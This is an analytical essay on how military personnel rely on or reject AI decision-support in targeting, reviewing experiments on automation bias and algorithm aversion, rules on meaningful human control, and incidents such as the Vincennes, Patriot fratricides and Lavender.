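The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), concerns decision-support systems, which analyse large amounts of intelligence and suggest targets for officers to approve or reject. Journalists have reported that Israel used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

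Participants assessed intelligence from either the system or human analysts. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's description of the project, left open whether they would defer to the system because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the system's limitations and doubts about who would be responsible for its errors.

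According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily if human officers, not the system, had supplied the intelligence, particularly where heavy collateral damage was likely. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Similarly, in the Wolfsburg company experiment, more students turned to the human consultant when failure could ruin the company. But in a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed their answers about as often in response to an algorithm as to a human analyst, so military personnel do not always favour the human source.

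The gap may be larger because serious harm makes people trust a machine less. But the same pattern could also arise if people trusted the system slightly less than they trusted the officers at every level of harm. Suppose that destroying a genuine target is worth *B*, that the strike causes civilian harm *C* whether or not the intelligence is right, and that hitting a mistaken target achieves nothing. Someone who thinks the intelligence is right with probability *p* should approve the strike only if *pB* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*.

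Suppose this person thinks that the human officers are right 90% of the time and the system 80%. If *C* is 30% of *B*, they approve the strike whichever source recommends it. If *C* is 85% of *B*, they approve the officers' target and reject the system's. At 95%, they reject both. The source of the intelligence therefore affects their decision only when *C* is 85% of *B*, although their opinion of the system never changes.

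Real officers would not apply such a crude rule, and under the law of armed conflict, civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is hard to express as a ratio. But the calculation shows that the gap could change either because distrust grew or because participants believed throughout that the two sources differed in accuracy. Researchers could tell participants that both sources had been right in 90 of 100 earlier cases. If participants believed this and the gap disappeared, beliefs about accuracy would have caused the gap. If they were still reluctant to attack the system's targets when many civilians were at risk, they would seem to object to a machine's role in the decision itself.

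The effect of extra information gives some support to the first explanation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources, while the abstract says only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion. In either case, people who could see some of the evidence cared less about whether a person or a machine had assembled it. Someone with a firm moral objection to machine targeting would have had less reason to change their mind.

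The gap could have closed because people approved more of the system's targets, or because they became more critical of the human officers' targets as well. These two changes would affect civilians quite differently. The abstract also reports "more thoughtful evaluations", but these could lead officers to approve either more strikes or fewer.

A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier on Security, writes that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If that is right, the evidence for the effect of explanations comes partly from comparing the two experiments, and differences between their participants could account for some of the apparent effect. The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. Approval rates thus reflect attitudes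 to the war as well as to the source of the intelligence, so judging reliance on the AI requires comparing approval rates for AI and human analysts.

### What a lower approval rate says about automation bias

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars who assume that officers will simply defer to a machine. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people are especially deferential to targets chosen by a machine. It is weaker evidence of how many of the machine's mistakes they would catch.

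If officers approve 90% of the mistaken targets that human analysts suggest and 80% of those that a system suggests, they are more cautious about the system but still approve most of its mistakes. Researchers would need to know which suggested targets were genuine to measure either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

Press reports suggest that real operators behaved differently, and that many trusted Lavender so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Another commenter on Schneier on Security, who quotes the paper's passage about these reports, wonders whether participants were more careful because they knew that researchers were watching them.

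Working conditions could also explain the difference. An operator with a long queue of targets may check each one less carefully than someone who considers a few cases for a survey. The same operator might approve a human analyst's targets just as quickly, so quick approvals do not prove special trust in a machine. Testing for such trust would require records of approvals for both sources under the same workload, and later evidence of which targets were genuine.

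### Choosing a convoy route when the advisers disagree

In the strike experiments, each recommendation came from one source. In *Human-Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011), Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes asked people to choose a route for a military convoy using conflicting information from a human adviser and an automated tool. They varied how exposed the routes were to attack. People followed the human less often when the risk was high, which suggests that they relied more on the tool.

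This is the opposite of the Israeli result, but the tasks differ. A convoy leader has to choose some route, and the danger is to their own side. An officer who doubts a proposed strike can refuse it, which protects the civilians near the target and avoids causing a death directly. People may therefore use a tool more when it could help them avoid danger and less when it recommends that they cause harm.

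*Leading the Convoy* reports a later experiment based on the same task. It compared 126 university students (average age 19) with 29 members of special operations forces (average age 38). Participants could take the route the tool recommended, the one the human recommended, or one that neither had recommended. The researchers counted the last choice as self-reliance.

A larger share of the special operations members than of the students relied on themselves (*p* = 0.011). The students relied somewhat more on the tool (*p* = 0.11) and on the human (*p* = 0.7), but chance could easily explain either difference. The abstract gives 0.028 as the chi-square statistic for the overall comparison, but this must be the *p*-value, because a statistic that small would mean that the two groups made almost identical choices.

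The special operations members also saw less risk in the situation than the students did, with average ratings of 3.14 and 4.52. They found the task less demanding, with average workload ratings of 32 and 46. The students' higher perceived risk may explain why they relied more on the advice, but the groups also differed in age, training and experience of planning under threat. Any of these could have affected both how much risk they perceived and which route they chose.

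The measure of self-reliance is also weak because it would count someone who studied the map carefully and concluded that the tool was right as relying on the tool, and someone who picked the remaining route at random as relying on their own reasoning. Recording participants' choices before they saw any advice would help to separate these cases.

### Senior officers and AI for strategic decisions

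Decisions to start or escalate a war could lead to far more deaths than a single strike. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examined officers' attitudes to AI for such decisions, using a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These colleges teach senior officers who go on to plan campaigns and advise on strategy. The experiment varied the features of an imagined AI system, including its use, outcomes and oversight.

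Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, and when humans kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and trusted a system more if it was subject to international oversight. Their lower trust in lethal systems suggests that officers become more cautious about AI when its decisions involve killing. Because a conjoint experiment varies purpose separately from precision, this lower trust is less likely to come from officers assuming that lethal systems are less precise.

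The average effect of purpose still leaves an important question open. Suppose officers rated four kinds of system from 1 to 5, with either of these results:

| System | First possible result | Second possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal, precise | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Non-lethal, imprecise | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Lethal, precise | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Lethal, imprecise | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A lethal purpose lowers average trust by half a point in both columns. In the first column, officers trust lethal systems less however precise they are. In the second, they trust a precise lethal system almost as much as a precise non-lethal one, and mainly distrust lethal systems that are imprecise. Greater precision would therefore remove most of the distrust in the second case but not in the first. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they examine combinations of features as well as the average effect of each.

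The findings also do not fit well with Lushenko's definition of trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which he separates from judgements about legitimacy or rightful conduct. A lethal purpose does not make an equally precise system less reliable, so officers who trust it less for that reason may be objecting to the use rather than doubting the performance. International oversight raises the same problem, since officers may take it as a sign either that someone has tested the system properly or that using it is legitimate.

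The experiment did not measure reliance or delegation, because no officer received a recommendation from an AI and decided whether to follow it. Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems when asked about them in advance. But an officer who asks for precision and oversight in a survey might still accept a wrong recommendation in a crisis, and in the experiment with US Army aviators, trust questionnaires did not predict how long participants left the automation on.

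Lushenko warns that trust may be partly performative, because military leaders set norms and subordinates adapt to them. Officers may express more confidence in a new system than they feel if commanders favour it, or exaggerate their caution if official policy stresses human judgement. These norms could affect survey answers more than decisions made alone and under time pressure, though they might also affect decisions made among colleagues in a headquarters.

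He expects the attitudes he measured to apply at other levels of war, from tactics to campaign planning. This is plausible because the officers are responsible for connecting tactical operations to strategic aims, and he cites a survey in which senior British officers considered largely similar factors at all three levels. But he also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. People might want the same qualities in both kinds of system but rely on them very differently, because a staff can debate a strategic recommendation for days, while a gunner may have only seconds to decide.

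An older and more disputed finding concerns danger to one's own troops. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators were among those who contested the finding. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because these drones usually have a remote human pilot. Soldiers under fire may want a pilot who can see the ground and shares some of their danger, which is different from preferring human judgement to a computer's.

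### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The experiment tested "Vision AI", which labels what a soldier can already see by drawing a box around an object in a video picture and naming it, for example as a building or a vehicle. The Australian team had recommended stricter controls after an earlier pilot study.

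Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. An unknown person appeared in each clip, and the cadet could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A weapon alone was not enough, because they had learned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

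The researchers filmed two series of clips. One showed a person in civilian or military clothes holding a rifle or a camera. The other showed a man or a woman holding a gun or a phone. Every combination appeared with correct labels, with incorrect labels and without labels, making 24 clips. The right decision depended on the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law, so the researchers could tell whether the labels improved or worsened decisions.

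Dobos and colleagues found no detectable effect in either direction. They suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. This challenges both those who expect such tools to prevent mistakes and those who fear that soldiers will follow them blindly, since both groups assume that people will pay attention to the tools.

The ease of the task could greatly affect how often people repeat an aid's mistakes, even if their opinion of the aid stays the same. Suppose two people each use an aid that they believe is 90% accurate, threats and harmless people are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Without help, one person is right 72% of the time, like the participants in the first drone experiment, and the other is right 98% of the time. If both combine their own impression with the aid's answer in the best possible way, and their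 errors are independent of the aid's, the first will be wrong about 90% of the time when the aid is wrong. The second will be wrong only about 6% of the time in those cases, because their own evidence is much better.

The cadets had another reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. Of the 24 clips, eight had correct labels and eight had incorrect ones. A cadet could also see a camera on the screen and notice that the label was wrong, whereas the drone participants never learned whether the robot had been right. Ignoring an aid that fails often and visibly is appropriate reliance rather than aversion. More accurate labels might have influenced the cadets more, even on the rare occasions when they were wrong.

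A cadet's decision to shoot is also an indirect measure of whether the cadet believed the label. A cadet might accept that an object was a rifle and still hold fire because the person holding it had shown no hostile intent. Asking cadets what the person was holding, as well as whether they would shoot, would show whether the labels changed what they thought they saw.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, or about 324 for each kind of label if the three kinds were equally common. If the cadets were right 90% of the time without labels and every decision was independent, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of seven or eight percentage points. It could easily have missed a change of five points, which is about the largest improvement that the Belgian cadets' recommendations seem to have produced on the moral trials.

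Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in their own senses, but suggest that some of the ethical concern about vision AI is premature. The experiment supports that view only for clear scenes. Soldiers have most to gain from a label when a figure is distant, partly hidden or visible only briefly, but a wrong label is also hardest to reject in those conditions.

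The experiment varied who might die, since a cadet could shoot a person holding a camera or fail to stop someone aiming a rifle at a colleague. But the correct decision also differed between these clips. To isolate the effect of civilian harm, researchers could show the same armed attacker either alone or with a stated number of civilians in the line of fire, and compare how much the labels changed the cadets' decisions in each version.

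### Where the results differ

The experiments measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Task | Participants | What varied | Behaviour or attitude measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving strikes | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Source of the intelligence, collateral damage and detail | Willingness to approve a strike | Less approval for the system's targets, especially with high collateral damage; a smaller gap with more detail |
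| Choosing a convoy route, original version | Volunteers | Risk of attack | Route chosen | Less reliance on the human adviser at high risk |
| Choosing a convoy route, later version | 126 students and 29 special operations members | Participants' background | Route chosen | More self-reliance among the special operations members |
| Judging AI for strategic decisions | Officers at two US war colleges | Features of an imagined system | Stated trust | More trust for non-lethal uses, precision, human control and oversight |
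| Deciding whether to shoot | 81 Australian cadets | Correct, incorrect or no labels, and the person's appearance | Decision to shoot | No detectable effect of the labels |

The two studies with the clearest evidence of caution about lethal AI asked people to approve strikes or to say how much they trusted a system. In both, caution about the machine is hard to separate from caution about killing. The original convoy experiment, where people had to act on information they were given, found the opposite result. The Australian cadets could see for themselves, so the labels gave them little extra information.

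None of these experiments had a civilian version of the same task. Freel and colleagues did compare a military role with a civilian one, but they measured trust rather than reliance, and the two roles also involved different dangers.

A direct test would also need many participants if it included human advice for comparison. Suppose each person accepts or rejects one piece of advice, from either a classifier or a human, in a task labelled either military or civilian, and about half of them accept. Researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for human advice that was ten percentage points larger under the military label. That is four times as many as they would need to detect a ten-point difference between two groups. They could recruit fewer people if each person judged many images, provided the analysis accounted for the similarity among one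 person's answers.

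## What this means for human control of military AI

Governments have written rules for military AI without waiting for such a test. Most of these rules depend on a person who can judge a machine's output and overrule it when it is wrong. Accident investigations and reports from recent wars give some idea of how well people do this under pressure.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control requires that people, not machines, effectively determine and answer for the use of force. Diplomats and campaigners often use the phrase without explaining how to tell whether someone has such control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a more definite account by proposing two conditions, adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions.

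Under the tracking condition, a system must respond both to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand how the system works and accept moral responsibility for using it.

Suppose a classifier labels a shape in a thermal image as a rocket launcher, and an officer has to approve a strike on it. The commander wants to destroy launchers, but not one beside an occupied house. If a family moves into the house after the drone took the picture, tracking requires either the software or the officer to detect this and stop the strike. An officer who sees only the old picture and its label cannot do this, however careful they are.

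Suppose the shape is a farm trailer. The developer knows that the classifier confuses trailers with launchers, but doesn't know that anyone will use it over farmland. The commander assumes that the officer will catch any mistakes, and the officer doesn't know which mistakes to expect. All three contributed to the strike, but none of them understood enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* presents these conditions as necessary, so a system that meets both might still lack meaningful human control. The conditions apply to the whole system of people and machines, whereas experiments on reliance test only one person in it. A hasty approval does not necessarily violate the tracing condition if a commander has knowingly accepted the risk. But a commander who relies on officers to catch errors they seldom catch has misunderstood the system, and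 experiments can reveal that misunderstanding.

People also need time to exercise control. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) argues that people must be able to override a machine before it does harm. He considers a fighter pilot who supervises several armed drones and, in the rush of combat, fails to notice that the software has listed a civilian aircraft as a threat. A pilot with no time to check has to rely on the software whether or not they trust it. Low scores on a trust questionnaire would therefore not show that the pilot was checking the software's output.

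### What the rules ask of operators

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive also calls for realistic testing, adequate training, and controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. It does not set a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of the machine's errors that operators must be able to catch.

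The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. It also defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. Under that definition, an operator who approves a computer's suggestion after a glance has arguably selected the target as much as one who studied the evidence for an hour.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says the order is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the 2023 text remains current.

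The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would also forbid the armed forces to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That wording could cover software that recommends targets. But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the bill does not explain what such judgement would involve.

The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration is not legally binding, but it urges states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

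In May 2025, a United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons produced a provisional text that, according to Kahn and colleagues, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detection would be demanding, because armed forces would have to find out how their operators respond when the machine is wrong. Both this passage and the one in the declaration cover the danger of following a machine too readily, but not the danger of rejecting good advice.

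The UN text has not become a treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that a week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 countries in the underlying convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

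The most detailed duties are in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

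However, the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even civilian organisations do not yet have to comply with Article 14. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Written principles do not guarantee much either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each helping to build a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects cannot represent the more than 300 that the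 Pentagon is building, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an armed force cannot know how often its operators accept wrong output.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harmful algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system, Aegis. The official investigation, by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that claim.

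The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left the identification equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas airport, where the flight began, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort its data without realising it.

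Aegis had therefore collected the right data, but it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew had to work that out from the height, speed and transponder signals it supplied. They misread or overlooked correct information rather than rejecting a correct classification. Fogarty did not attribute the mistake to distrust of the computer, so the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

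It is better evidence of how pressure and poor displays can affect a decision. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The large screens in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude, so he depended on what others read out from smaller screens.

### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews acted on incorrect information from their system. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed.

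The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited access to information from other units. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

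Enemark describes such incidents as probable cases of over-trust. The inquiry's findings about training fit that description, but its findings also show that the crew had few ways to discover the mistake. Any other crew with the same minute to decide and the same rules and information might well have fired too.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also pointed to the scale of the operation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare fault in identifying friendly aircraft could be fatal. But the review found that Patriots had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth. A crew that ignored the system would have avoided the mistaken launches but left people on the ground unprotected.

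### Lavender and Maven

Reports about Israel's targeting system Lavender conflict on how carefully people reviewed its output. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the officers understood that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

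The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews took only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in the Washington Post and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

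These accounts could each be right about different units or different weeks of the war. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any. It would be unwise to treat the 20-second figure as an established fact about Israeli practice or a measurement of automation bias.

Even less is public about how American officers used Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used it extensively, and that senior commanders received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. They consider such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

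They also describe earlier use of Maven by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group handled about 100 times as many. Much of the reduction in staff may have been in clerical work, such as transferring data between systems, so people may not have spent less time judging each target. Reports of faster targeting in Iran also don't show how often officers rejected Maven's output or how often it was wrong.

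### Why approval is not the same as control

An officer controls a decision only if finding a good reason to object would change the outcome. That requires time, evidence other than the machine's label, and the authority to refuse. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but very little time or other evidence. An officer who only confirms that a target is a man would not discover that he is the wrong man.

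Serious consequences do not reliably make people check more carefully. In the drone simulation, participants still gave way to the robot in most disagreements. Serious consequences can also make people more reluctant to act but no better at finding mistakes. Suppose a system suggests 100 targets, of which 90 are genuine and ten are mistaken. An uneasy officer who rejects one in five at random approves 72 genuine targets and eight mistaken ones, so 10% of the approved strikes are still mistakes. An officer who catches half of the mistakes and rejects nothing else approves 90 genuine targets and five mistaken ones, so about 5% of the approved strikes are mistakes.

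The uneasy officer spares some people who would otherwise have died. But if a military needs a set number of targets and asks the system for more, even that benefit disappears, because one in ten of the replacements will also be a mistake.

Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If officers catch half of the mistakes of a 90% accurate system but only a tenth of the mistakes of a 99% accurate one, the first leaves five uncorrected mistakes per 100 suggestions and the second leaves 0.9. The second system is much safer, but the officers contribute little to its safety because they correct only one mistake in every 1,000 suggestions. A government could defend such a system by pointing to its accuracy,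 but it could not honestly credit human review with keeping civilians safe.

It is also dangerous to treat the officer's signature as proof of responsibility. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when a system gave them recommendations, so an officer may feel that the machine made the decision while the commander believes the officer made it.

### When rejecting the machine costs lives

Rejecting a machine's recommendations can lead to more force as well as less, because the machine may recommend either attack or restraint. An officer who distrusts all its labels equally will dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school. In air defence, ignoring the machine can let a missile through.

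Whether a crew should wait for more evidence depends partly on how likely an alarm is to be a real missile. Suppose a battery receives 100 alarms, of which 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft carrying two people each. If the crew wait, they avoid four of the five mistaken launches but fail to stop ten missiles, each of which kills five people. Waiting therefore saves eight lives and loses 50. Now suppose that 95 of the alarms are friendly aircraft and only five are missiles. At the same rates, waiting saves about 152 lives and loses about three.

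A general instruction to be sceptical of automation would therefore do harm in the first situation and help in the second. Crews need to know how common real attacks and false alarms are, and commanders need to update that information as the fighting changes.

Fear of blame may also make people too reluctant to act. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad. If inquiries follow the same pattern, a crew may expect more trouble for shooting down a friendly aircraft than for letting through a missile that kills as many people. The rules that mention only automation bias do not correct this.

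### Pace and thresholds

The people who review targets usually do not decide how many they must review. One officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same work would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. If commanders want all the names reviewed within weeks and assign only a few officers, those officers cannot spend half an hour on each name, however careful they are.

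In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior US military official says the pressure to find new targets grows during a war. After about two weeks, he says, forces are working through their prepared list and start demanding more. The article also finds little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

Commanders can also decide how much evidence the system needs before it names someone. Suppose that a strict threshold names 5,000 fighters and 2,000 civilians, while a looser one names 7,000 fighters and 6,000 civilians. Careless reviewers catch a quarter of the mistakes, and careful reviewers catch half. The number of civilians they wrongly approve as targets is as follows:

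| Reviewers | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Careful | 1,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, careful reviewers with the loose threshold approve twice as many civilians as careless reviewers with the strict one, so the commander's choice of threshold matters more than the reviewers' tendency to follow the machine. Looser thresholds also give reviewers more work, which may make them less careful.

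If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, what happened had more to do with the choice of threshold than with officers trusting a machine too much. A person makes that choice, and investigators can trace it to them. But a rule that requires only human approval of each target does not limit what threshold that person can choose.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

The American directive and the Political Declaration both ask for training as a remedy. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less often than the public, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that the cadets' lessons on AI were the reason. Skitka and colleagues published a more direct test in 2000, using simulated flights in which nobody faced real danger or imagined killing anyone. Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no more likely to notice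 problems the aid had missed. Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may therefore reduce only the first kind of error.

In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. This is a reason to doubt that a second signature on a strike order adds much protection. The European rule on biometric matches is stricter because it requires the two people to check separately. If each person independently missed half of the mistakes, both would miss only a quarter of them, but two officers who share a screen and expectations are likely to miss the same ones.

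Designers can also try to make people think before they accept advice, which they call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this on about 200 online participants who chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

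Choosing ingredients is a routine task, and there is little evidence that answering first also helps when lives seem to depend on the answer. Participants in the drone simulation answered first and still deferred to the robot. They might have deferred more often otherwise, but the experiment did not test this. In an air-defence crew with one minute to act, waiting for each person to record an independent answer could also use up the time needed for checking.

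Explanations, at least, have been part of an experiment on lethal decisions. When Israeli personnel received more detailed information, the gap narrowed between their willingness to approve targets chosen by a system and targets chosen by human officers, but this does not show that they found more of the mistakes. An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing, as Haduong and Smith suspected after highlighting words in the hotel reviews.

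Telling operators how a system performed in tests could help them decide when to follow it, and the West Point cadets did take claims about testing into account. But a test result applies only to the conditions tested. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from aerial images of Houston but might not work well in Germany or Russia. It also cites research showing that few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

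Suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time learns that a system scored 95% in tests. With no other information, the operator should follow the system when the two disagree. If the system's accuracy has fallen to 70% in unfamiliar terrain, the operator should usually keep their own answer, but the 95% figure will encourage them to follow the system. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the systems perform well and where they do not.

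Allowing time to verify has the clearest connection to past accidents, since a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Its effect on reliance is less certain. Haduong and Smith found the worst results when people had only 30 seconds to judge each hotel review, but they combined the time limit with a bonus, and a misjudged review harmed nobody. No experiment on lethal decisions has yet varied the time for checking while keeping the task and the advice the same. Extra time also helps only if people have something to check the advice against, such as a recent image or a report from another source.

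Armed forces could test all these remedies in exercises by adding known mistakes to the recommendations that officers review. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of luggage. An exercise with ten planted mistakes would give a very imprecise estimate of the share that officers catch. With 100, spread across many officers, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The test should also count how many genuine targets and correct warnings the officers reject, because otherwise someone who refused every recommendation would get a perfect score.
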